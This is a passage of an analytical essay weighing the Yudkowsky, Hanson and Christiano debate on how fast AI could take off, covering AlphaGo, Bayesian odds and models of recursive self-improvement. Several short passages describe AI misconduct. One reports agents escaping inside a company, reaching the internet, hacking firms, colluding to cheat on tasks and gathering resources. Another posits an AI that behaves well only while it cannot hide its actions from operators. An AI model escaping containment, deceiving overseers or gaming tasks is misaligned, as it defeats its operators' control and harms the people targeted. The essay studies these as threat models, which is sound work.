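This smoothing works only if each advance affects few tasks. If one method put half the tasks ten years ahead, the average would jump by five years. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends much more on how widely AlphaGo's method applies than on how strong it made the program. He had some evidence of breadth, since a single DeepMind program had learned dozens of Atari games from pixels, and AlphaZero soon learned chess and shogi as well as Go. But these are all games with a score, and such games are a small part of the economy.

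One reader of Hanson's 2017 reply noted that humans never evolved separate modules for physics, chemistry and programming. All three came from abilities that evolved for other purposes, so an AI might also acquire them together. Another reader compared the brain to a toolbox, which has no special tool for building wardrobes but can still be used to build one because it contains many tools that each do a small part of many jobs. On this view, an AI would need most of the tools before it became general, and its developers could add them one at a time. AlphaGo's success doesn't show which view is right, because AlphaGo did only one job.

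### One more simple tool

Hanson pointed out that computer scientists already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which predicts one quantity from others by fitting a line. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition. But programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. Hanson argued that in such systems the details matter far more than the architecture. He had never claimed that people had found all the simple tools, so finding another was hardly evidence against his view.

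One reader thought this gave AlphaGo Zero too little credit. Earlier chess and Go programs were complicated combinations of parts, many of which encoded knowledge about the game. DeepMind removed such parts and the program got stronger. A method that replaces several older tools and needs less game-specific knowledge is at least some evidence that general AI will need less hand-built detail than Hanson supposed. The reader also saw AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth case of this kind, after neural networks' successes in image recognition and on Atari games.

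The reader's objection seems right but incomplete. Dropping the human games came with the smallest rating gain in the AlphaGo series, and details remained useful, since Wu's refinements made KataGo learn far more efficiently. Even in Go, then, a simple method reached superhuman strength first, and smaller ideas together later greatly reduced the compute needed to reach it.

A fair test of Yudkowsky's view, from the same discussion, is whether AI systems keep getting more capable over many years without getting more complicated. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence for his view than any single program.

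### Large lumps and long leads

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large pieces. He thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements, and in 2016 he asked people who believed AI was different to show it with data. They could examine many software projects to see whether some type of AI produced unusually large and general advances from small teams.

Hanson offered some data in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). The most cited papers receive only a fairly small fraction of all citations, and the distribution looks much the same in every academic field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, and that it didn't fit the idea that every team makes equal progress at all times. But he thought it was no lumpier than other advances in computing over the previous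 70 years.

Citations are a weak measure of lumpiness because they record how many researchers used an idea, which may have little to do with how much it improved performance. AI Impacts' own study of technological trends is more relevant. It found a clear jump of more than ten years' progress in 16 of 38 trends, so jumps on the scale of AlphaGo's are not especially rare. The same finding supports Hanson in another way, since most of those jumps did not give anyone control of the world.

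In an essay linked from *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson said a foom would need an advance that was very lumpy, improved abilities broadly, and stayed secret within one project for a long time. He considered each of these quite rare. A reader of *What are reasonable AI fears* objected that the first two tend to occur together, because a system that could improve itself would also progress quickly. That would make the combination more common. If one advance in ten had each property and the properties were independent, one in a thousand would have all three. If every very lumpy advance were also broad, one in a hundred would.

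AlphaGo's method was not secret for long. Yudkowsky noted in 2016 that DeepMind had published it for the October version. A year later, he suggested that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero, either because Google had chips that others couldn't get or because DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas. Neither advantage held rivals back for more than about one to three years, and KataGo's low training cost suggests that the chips were less of a barrier than he thought.

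DeepMind also built on work from the wider field. Other researchers had developed Monte Carlo tree search and residual networks, and the first AlphaGo trained on games that people had played on the Go server KGS. Yudkowsky was right that this was not trade in finished components, but freely published ideas can keep rivals close together just as well as trade can.

Whether a lead of one to three years supports the fast view depends on how quickly general AI would transform the world. A one-year lead would be ample if the transformation took weeks, but if it took a decade, rivals could copy the leader several times over. The Go record therefore can't establish that a project would have a decisive lead unless one already assumes a short takeoff.

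### What makes Go easier than the world

AlphaGo Zero could teach itself because its developers could give it the exact rules. A program that knows the rules can work out the result of any move with certainty, play millions of games at the cost of electricity alone, and find out who won each one. Go players also see the whole board, choose from a few hundred moves at most, and have exactly opposite interests. Few problems outside games have all these features. One reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that physicists find it hard to simulate even simple systems of atoms accurately.

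Being able to simulate games quickly probably matters most for the speed of progress. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. If each game had been a real experiment lasting one day, running them one after another would have taken over 13,000 years. Running 10,000 at a time would still have taken 16 months. Faster chips would not shorten that time, although an AI that learned more from each experiment would need fewer experiments.

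Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He agreed that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but replied that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. He argued that critics would now have to assume both that the real world contains facts that even a very fast thinker can learn only slowly, and that an AI couldn't quickly absorb the facts people have already collected. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because the world ends if it is false, and suggested writing it down and watching for evidence against it.

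His reply has some force. Humans had the same rules and could also play as many games as they had time for, so AlphaGo Zero shows how much faster a machine can learn when both have unlimited practice. But the dispute is about what happens when practice is slow or expensive, which that comparison doesn't test. The last part of his reply is stronger. An AI can read what humans have written without repeating their experiments, which would let it catch up with human knowledge quickly. Going well beyond that knowledge could still require new experiments in some fields, though probably not in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many results by itself.

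Go's simplicity can also make AI look less dangerous than it is. Yudkowsky argued that superhuman play in a game with known rules is less surprising than superhuman reasoning would be in the wider world. In his example, someone in the eleventh century who saw a diagram of an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because the explanation depends on physics that nobody yet knew. Similarly, an AI that understood the world better than people do could find solutions that no one would recognise as solutions. This is a good reason to think that a superhuman general AI would have larger effects than a superhuman Go program, but it doesn't show that an AI would become superhuman quickly.

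### How much AlphaGo should change anyone's mind

Yudkowsky presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence and not as proof, and Hanson also accepted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong. The remaining disagreement is about how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule gives a way to state this:

new odds of a fast takeoff = old odds × (chance of AlphaGo's story under the fast view / chance of it under the gradual view)

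Suppose, purely for illustration, that what happened in Go was twice as likely under the fast view. A person who began with even odds would move to two to one, or a probability of about 67%. The table shows the result for other starting points and ratios.

| Ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1% | 12% | 55% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 5 | 5% | 36% | 83% |

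In 2023, Hanson put the probability of the whole foom scenario at much less than 1%. He could accept a ratio of five and still consider the scenario very unlikely, so even complete agreement about AlphaGo might not bring the two men much closer to agreeing about takeoff.

Justifying a particular ratio requires an estimate of how likely each view made the event before it happened. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had forecast AlphaGo. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted it and that he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He read this as a sign that reality was even more extreme than his position. But it also means that his position, as he applied it at the time, didn't make AlphaGo likely, and for the ratio to be two, Hanson's position would have to have made it only half as likely as Yudkowsky's did.

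Past technologies give a rough limit on the ratio. AI Impacts found ten-year jumps in 16 of 38 trends, or 42%. If the gradual view gives any field that same chance of a jump, the ratio can't exceed 2.4, even if the fast view made a jump certain. The true limit is probably higher, because AI Impacts went looking for trends with jumps. A ratio well above two would also have to rely on something rarer than a jump, such as a program getting better when its makers removed human knowledge.

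The ratio also shrinks if people choose the example after the fact. Suppose the fast view gives each field a 10% chance of an AlphaGo-like jump in a given decade, and the gradual view gives it 5%. For a field chosen in advance, a jump is twice as likely under the fast view, so the ratio is two. But if observers watch 20 independent fields and discuss whichever one jumps, the chance of at least one jump is 88% under the fast view and 64% under the gradual view. The ratio falls to 1.4, which would raise the probability of the fast view from 50% to only 58%.

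Hanson made a similar point about time with an analogy to terrorism. A big attack is some evidence that attacks have become more frequent, but every day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, and the whole record may show no change. If the same 10% and 5% were chances per year instead of per decade, a year with a jump would double the odds of the fast view, and about 13 years without one would bring them back to where they started.

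Predictions made in advance avoid much of this trouble because researchers can check them against evidence that didn't exist when they were made. Yudkowsky made one in January 2016, when he wrote that the next sign might be a similarly abrupt jump in machines' ability to program, to a level still below that of humans.

### After large language models

Large language models gave both men much more relevant evidence, since a single model can do many kinds of work. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more compute.

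He also concluded that if developers could scale systems to human level or somewhat beyond without self-improvement, AI might stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began. This weakens the picture of a single leap. He wasn't sure that it would help anyone, but such a period could give people time to react, which the fastest scenarios don't allow.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the debate slightly in Hanson's favour. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising. But he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, whereas progress after 2012 depended on enormous increases in compute. He also expected AI projects to have trouble using each other's improvements, but most of the field adopted one type of neural network,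 the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text.

Language models also complicate the claim about human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero used a simple method and learned without human games. Language models also use a simple method, but developers trained them on a large share of everything people have written, and Google's PaLM 2 paper listed more authors for data than for architecture. This data looks like what Hanson called content. The reviewer thought the answer depended on whether future general AI would more closely resemble GPT-4 or AlphaGo Zero, which was uncertain in 2023. Yudkowsky has said that in the original debate he argued for general minds over specialised modules, using the example that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", but the reviewer couldn't find this argument in the book of the debate.

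Hanson changed his mind much less. In *Foom Update* (2022), he conceded that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture", though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. He saw no support for foom, because the systems did almost nothing to improve themselves and the best was not much better than the second or third best. That the leading systems were so close is evidence against a single project getting far ahead, and it matches how soon others rebuilt AlphaGo. His point about self-improvement now looks weaker, because AI agents could automate software tasks lasting hours by 2025, and software is much of what an AI laboratory makes.

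*The Problem* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others, still used board games to argue that AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. It said that board-game programs had spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. This is a fair description of Go but not of chess, where the best programs and the world champions stayed closely matched for years. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat Go as a better guide than chess.

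Hanson's response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was mostly about what AIs would want, but he also questioned whether people could influence AI only at an early stage (Hanson 2025, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*). He suggested there might instead be a long period in which people could reward some AI behaviour and react to the rest. Some people said that AI differs from human descendants because it may change faster. He replied that he didn't see why clock time should matter more than the number of events the minds involved live through. But clock time matters a great deal for humans who have to respond to AI. By autumn 2026 he was writing mainly about culture and morality, and only one of the 12 posts on his blog between 18 September and 26 October had AI in its title.

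*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) describes an Anthropic model that could hack at the level of a nation state by March 2026, and OpenAI agents that got loose inside the company in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Several groups of agents came and went over the summer, working together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These systems were dangerous well before they were superintelligent, which fits the intermediate period that Yudkowsky had thought possible in 2021 better than it fits a leap straight past human ability. We can't tell from these events how long that period will last.

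## The argument from smooth trends to a gradual takeoff

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AlphaGo was years ahead of its trend. He thinks the jump was possible because so few people had been trying to write a strong Go program, and he expects general AI to be different. In a 2018 essay and the 2021 debate, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Most technologies improve steadily. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first.
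2. Large jumps happen mainly where few people have worked and little money is at stake.
3. General AI is worth so much that it will attract enormous effort well before anyone finishes it.
4. Progress towards general AI should therefore be steadier than progress in Go, and weaker systems should transform the world before the strongest ones exist.

He also put the argument in terms of funding. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world, because they would have had six months of enormous profits.

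Christiano isn't certain of any of this. He gave about a 30% chance of a takeoff that is fast by his world output test, and a 10 to 20% chance of the more extreme kind Yudkowsky expects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, puts the first figure at about a third and notes that Christiano is a gradualist only by comparison.

### Innovations and industries

Christiano described the disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". An innovation is a new idea that a small group makes work. An industry has thousands of people competing to improve a product, and its progress is the sum of many small gains. He thinks innovations rarely have large effects at first. The Wright brothers' plane had to get much better before it mattered economically, and flying became an industry during that time.

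Yudkowsky expects general AI to resemble the plane itself, or the first nuclear reactor. A research group would build a prototype that crosses some threshold, and the prototype would affect the world directly, without an industry growing up around it.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano, and he called them the outer limit of what seems plausible. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. But he estimated that the project used only a couple of percent of munitions spending. That figure seems to support Yudkowsky, because a small part of a very large industry produced a weapon thousands of times as powerful by weight as anything else the industry made.

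The third premise has held up well. In 2021 Christiano thought language modelling was still a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry, and he expected investment to grow enormously before AI transformed anything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies now spend a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

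### Whether effort makes progress smooth

Chess and Go offer a rough test of the second premise, because DeepMind applied nearly the same method to both. In Go, where most earlier programs came from individuals or pairs, the method ended up about ten years ahead of the trend. In chess, where many more programmers were at work, AlphaZero was only one or two years ahead. When Christiano asked Yudkowsky during the debate what he thought the chess graph looked like, Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that it would steepen a little for Deep Blue, level off, and then jump for DeepMind's programs. The ratings show no such jumps, which counts in Christiano's favour. But chess programs were also closer to perfect play, so they had less room for a jump however many people worked on them.

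One commenter thought Christiano might have cause and effect backwards. Ordinary researchers can make progress in fields with many small, profitable improvements, so those fields attract more people than fields whose next advance depends on one difficult idea. If so, AI's large workforce is evidence about the kind of progress available today, and a later advance could still depend on a difficult idea. Historical data can't easily settle this objection, because crowded fields would show smooth progress under either explanation.

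The same commenter asked how anyone decides where a field begins and ends. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After a surprise, a gradualist can always say that the winning idea came from an area where few people were working.

Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody notices the new method until it takes the lead, but in a large one, people invest in it well before then, so observers can track both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He also thinks a fundamental idea can be almost invisible on a performance graph. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, hardly shows on his mental picture of translation quality over time.

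Yudkowsky's main objection to the first premise was that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry and a measure that produce one. Christiano answered that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and he asked for one besides nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind. AI Impacts found clear jumps in 16 of 38 trends, so "most technologies improve steadily" is true only in a weak sense. However, jumps were rare in the broad measures of usefulness that Christiano cares about.

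Yudkowsky also doubted that large numbers of skilled people make outcomes smooth. While the two men were arguing in September 2021, markets were falling over the Chinese property company Evergrande's troubles, which he had read about several weeks earlier. If professional traders could react that late, he saw no reason to expect AI companies to invest early enough to smooth out the effects of AI.

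The comparison is limited because a share price can fall within minutes if enough people change their minds, whereas a stronger AI system takes months to build. Yudkowsky's example is more damaging to the third premise, because it suggests that investors could spend heavily on AI and still overlook the most important line of research.

### Systems that nearly work

Even if AI's abilities improve smoothly, their effects might not. Yudkowsky argued that a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is worth almost nothing, and that someone with 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium doesn't get even 10% of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also described a threshold specific to AI. A system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to behave well, but it has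 reason to stop once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

Christiano thought usefulness depends much more on how capable a system is than on whether it covers every case. He and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it not yet useful. He predicted that bad coding assistants would be followed by slightly less bad ones, and that these would speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe.

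That prediction came true. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. These systems were worth using even though people still had to fix their mistakes. A system that nearly works is therefore valuable for programming, at least, perhaps because a programmer can check its output before anything goes wrong more easily than a driver in a moving car can. The change was gradual in this sense, but it was also very fast.

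Christiano later turned the disagreement into a calculation. Suppose that, on the fast view, general AI could be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when takeoff begins, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff means passing two of the six steps. The fast view implies a two-thirds chance of this and the gradual view makes it nearly certain, so the odds should shift towards the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, four steps have passed and the factor is three. Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023.

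A critic replied that believing in a sudden takeoff implies nothing about how much money weaker systems will make, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Christiano answered that anyone who makes a claim about takeoff speed is also claiming that weaker systems won't transform the world first. He's right, but that doesn't justify spreading the fast view's expectations evenly from $10 million upwards. Someone could expect AI to become as important as the car or the internet, then level off, and still expect a sudden takeoff from a different kind of system. For that person, AI revenue of $100 billion a year would be weak evidence.

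### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the human species. Chimpanzees share perhaps 95% of the human brain's design but have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

Christiano's explanation is that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and abilities that aren't selected for can change very quickly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily. He also thought humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having larger brains, so the change would be an increase in something chimpanzees already had.

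Yudkowsky objected that elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. If size were enough, he argued, some large dinosaur should have become intelligent long ago, since a big brain would have been a relatively small burden on a big body. He concluded that the underlying design must have improved first. Christiano countered that birds are clever despite their very small brains, and that evolution often fails to produce things that are possible.

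Yudkowsky then imagined an investor who breeds cheetahs for speed. The investor would copy ideas from falcons and ignore early humans, who were slow, even though humans eventually built machines faster than either animal. Yudkowsky's point was that general intelligence might similarly look unprofitable until there is a lot of it. Christiano didn't accept the comparison. He argued that people who build robots or translation software already do intellectual work, so a partly general AI could help them long before it could replace them, whereas an early human was no help to a cheetah.

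Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted that humans far surpassed every other species, but Christiano noted that the nearest competitors were tens of millions of years behind, and that species can't copy one another. Companies can copy ideas, hire each other's staff and pool their money. The ape example therefore shows that a modest change in design can have huge effects, which is Yudkowsky's strongest point in this debate, but it's much weaker evidence that one AI project would achieve those effects alone.

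### EfficientZero

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent months looking for an event that would count against one of their views. In November 2021 Yudkowsky suggested EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, learns for itself how a game works. EfficientZero's mean and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best with that amount of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of modern AI, because it was a large leap in an area that DeepMind had worked on seriously.

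Yudkowsky and Christiano first had to agree on how to measure progress. Yudkowsky didn't think a ratio of scores meant much and wanted to know how much more practice the earlier programs would need to catch up, and Christiano accepted this measure. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher.

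Christiano then compared the result with the earlier trend. He guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, or eightfold altogether. At that rate, a fourfold gain is 16 months of progress. If that gain took a year, EfficientZero was four months ahead of schedule by AI Impacts' rule. Even a tenfold gain would have put it only about 15 months ahead.

Christiano also argued that MuZero was the wrong program to compare EfficientZero with. DeepMind hadn't designed MuZero to learn from so little practice, and a small academic group already had a better program for that task. EfficientZero combined that group's way of predicting what happens next with MuZero's tree search, and Christiano thought that combining the two would have been enough to beat the record. He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had put in as much effort as the EfficientZero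 project and failed, and would then have given such a large advance only a 10 to 20% chance.

Neither man conceded. EfficientZero failed as a refutation, though, because it is close to the trend even on Yudkowsky's preferred measure. In the exchange, Christiano agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from a crowded, well-funded line of research. He said he would be truly surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making useful robots. So far he has been right about where progress would come from. The most capable general systems grew out of language models, which attracted far more money than Atari games.

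Christiano never fully answered Yudkowsky's further argument that if EfficientZero is too obscure to count against the gradual view, smooth progress on equally obscure tests can't count for it. The same goes for progress in chess and Go, which have never been worth much money compared with computer chips or cars. So on Christiano's own account, the steady rise of chess ratings only weakly supports a gradual takeoff.

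### Programs that improve AI research

The history of game-playing AI contains no example of the feedback that matters most to the case for a fast takeoff, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Deep Blue couldn't design its successor, and AlphaGo Zero's training improved its play but not the training method.

A commenter on the debate suggested a very simple model of this feedback. Let A be the level of AI ability, h the yearly improvement that human researchers make, and r the yearly improvement that each unit of AI ability adds:

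dA/dt = h + rA

If A starts at zero, the solution is

A = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

Differentiating this gives h·e^(rt) as the total pace of progress. Humans contribute h and the AI contributes the rest, so their contributions are equal when e^(rt) = 2, which happens at t = ln 2 / r. If r is 0.35 a year, that takes about two years.

| Years | Pace, compared with humans alone | AI's share of progress | Ability, in units of h/r |
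|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 88% | 7 |

At first the AI's ability rises in almost a straight line, because humans do nearly all the work. Later it grows exponentially. The curve has no break, and nothing special happens when the AI overtakes the humans, although someone who saw only the beginning and the end would think something dramatic had happened in between.

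Several changes to the model would make the turn more abrupt, the simplest being a threshold. If AI contributes nothing until its ability reaches some level, the pace then jumps from h to h + rA. The same thing happens if people at first refuse to use AI for research, or aren't allowed to, and later start. If the jump comes when A is nine times h/r, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. Christiano accepts that a fast takeoff is very likely in such a case.

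A persistent bottleneck could have a similar effect. Suppose AI does 99% of research work almost instantly and humans still do the other 1% at their old speed. Research is then 100 times as fast as before, and automating the last 1% removes that limit. Christiano expects that by then humans will be making modest improvements to the output and won't be delaying the research.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a small change in one number can lead to a very different outcome. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction dies out. At 1.001, it grows exponentially until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, and the second has grown to about 22,000 times its original size.

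The speed of growth also depends on how long each generation lasts. A reaction that grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation needs almost 700 generations to double. In a reactor those can pass very quickly, but 700 three-month training runs would take about 175 years. A fast takeoff therefore requires either feedback well above the threshold or very short generations.

### How fast self-improvement would begin

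Christiano claims that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it will start at about the pace of the human progress it replaces. An AI that could double its own ability in ten seconds would come after one that needed a year, and that earlier system would already have overtaken human researchers. He expects a series of doublings that take a year each, then one that takes six months, then three, and so on. The doublings after AI takes over this work take only a year in total, so progress can still become extremely fast after a gradual start.

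His estimate that human-driven progress doubles efficiency once a year was somewhat low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 by one measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined the debate, helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find their remaining disagreement. Both agreed that an AI that needed two years to reach superintelligence would come before one that needed two hours. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve each year. At that rate, going from two years to two hours would take 13 years, so the slower system would reach superintelligence long before anyone built the faster one. Yudkowsky instead expected the time to drop abruptly, from never to something quite short, when a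 system acquires some missing ingredient.

He also questioned whether anyone could measure the pace of AI progress well enough to say that AI had matched it, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. That's a fair question, but the lack of a good measure doesn't mean the transition was sudden. A different weakness of Christiano's claim is that it assumes AI can replace human research bit by bit, which a threshold, a ban or a bottleneck could each prevent.

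### Newer models of automated research

Economists and AI researchers have recently built more detailed models of this feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is ability. Growth is exponential if p is one, and ability reaches infinity at a definite date if p is greater than one. Nobody expects ability to become literally infinite, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that such growth normally bends into an S-curve well before then. The equation is still useful for describing a period of accelerating progress.

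Ord objects that AI doesn't improve continuously. A developer trains a model, the model helps to build the next one, and each round takes time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, ability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round adds, because that would take infinitely many rounds. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which machines design faster machines. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

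Christiano's shrinking doublings follow the same pattern, so they would run into the same limit. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more. If ability doubled every six weeks while training still took three months, each new model would have to be four times as capable as the last. If the doubling time then halved to three weeks, each would have to be 16 times as capable. A developer could make these steps smaller by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Otherwise, the public record would show larger and larger steps between releases, even though the feedback was continuous. Ord warns that steps like these would leave society no chance to learn from moderately powerful systems.

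Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. They add up two effects of better algorithms, each expressed as the percentage change in the rate of progress that follows from a 1% gain:

total feedback = direct effect on later research + effect through more capable AI

The growth rate keeps rising by itself if the total exceeds one, and falls if the total is below one unless companies add people or computing power. In the simple model above, the total equals AI's share of progress, rA/(h + rA), which approaches one but never passes it. That model is a borderline case because it leaves out two opposing forces. Ideas get harder to find, but better AI could increase the return on each new idea.

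The difference between the two sides of the line is small at first. At a total of 0.9, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate by 21%, and at 1.1 it raises it by 26%. Researchers could cross the line without noticing, so Christiano has a good case that nothing need look abrupt at the time. But Yudkowsky is also right that the two paths eventually lead to completely different outcomes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky's comparison in one respect. In its model, AI research starts to amplify itself at a critical point of stability, not at a particular level of intelligence.

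Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough. Each extra point on a widely used index of AI ability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it has been rising.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI had automated all AI research. Their measure, returns to research effort, is above one if the growing AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. That's slightly slower than Christiano's doublings, which reach that speed in under a year. So these models support a smooth acceleration, but it would leave governments very little time to respond.

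It is much less certain whether anything else would get in the way. Research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments, so extra AI researchers may be of little use without that computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, and its two models give opposite answers. Labour can readily make up for scarce computing power in the baseline model, but not in the model that accounts for experiments near the scale of the largest systems.

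*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine. AI can become able to do more research tasks, or it can do the same tasks with less computing power. The first kind can't sustain an explosion alone, because it spreads a fixed supply of chips over more tasks without adding automated researchers. Tadepalli also criticises models in which more researchers can always make up for less able ones, since they imply that enough first-year computer science students would outdo one of the field's best researchers.

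Early figures from AI companies show what looks like a sudden rise. By Anthropic's count, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The simple model can produce the same rise in five months without a break, if r is 0.7 a year and the pace of progress doubles every year. The comparison is loose, because AI may take over the easier work first, and a quarter of the work may account for much less than a quarter of the progress.

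Cunningham and colleagues also separate AI's ability at AI research from its ability at most other work. The first could speed up while the second lagged, because better algorithms may help less with tasks outside AI research. Chan and colleagues add that companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of the automation of AI research could happen out of public view. Progress that looked gradual inside a company might then look sudden to everyone else, and weaker systems might not transform the economy before the strongest arrived. In 2021 Christiano considered a version of this, in which AI takes over its own improvement before it has had much economic effect, and called it unlikely but coherent.

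## Whether general AI has progressed more like chess or like Go

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, they had hardly any measurements of general AI. Two series of measurements can now be compared with the chess and Go ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, gives each general-purpose model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task each model can complete.

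### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index combines more than fifty tests. Few models have taken all of them, and the older tests are now too easy to separate the best models, so Epoch has to estimate how hard the tests are at the same time as how able the models are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for a companion index that covers only mathematics:

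chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is essentially the Elo formula with questions in place of opponents. As with Elo, only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

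In data from 1 September 2026, the record for ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 until early 2025. The record for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When OpenAI released the first reasoning model, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. General AI therefore made a small jump and then improved more than twice as fast.

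The next table extends the older line and shows how far ahead of it some of the later record holders were.

| Model | Release | Score | Older line | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 140.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 2.9 |

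The lead built up in small steps. AlphaGo's versions were about ten years ahead of the Go trend after two years, and general models were about three years ahead after a similar period. There is no jump against the newer line, since all 13 record holders from o1-mini to Fable 5 were within two months of it. They are this close partly because Epoch fitted the line to them.

Later models are a better test. Epoch's line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, and the next record should fall between about 164 and 174 nine times in ten. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists the latest record as 174, which is five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the expected range. The record presumably belongs to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as level on the index. The comparison is rough because the scores have probably been recalculated: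 Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, four points lower than in Epoch's September data.

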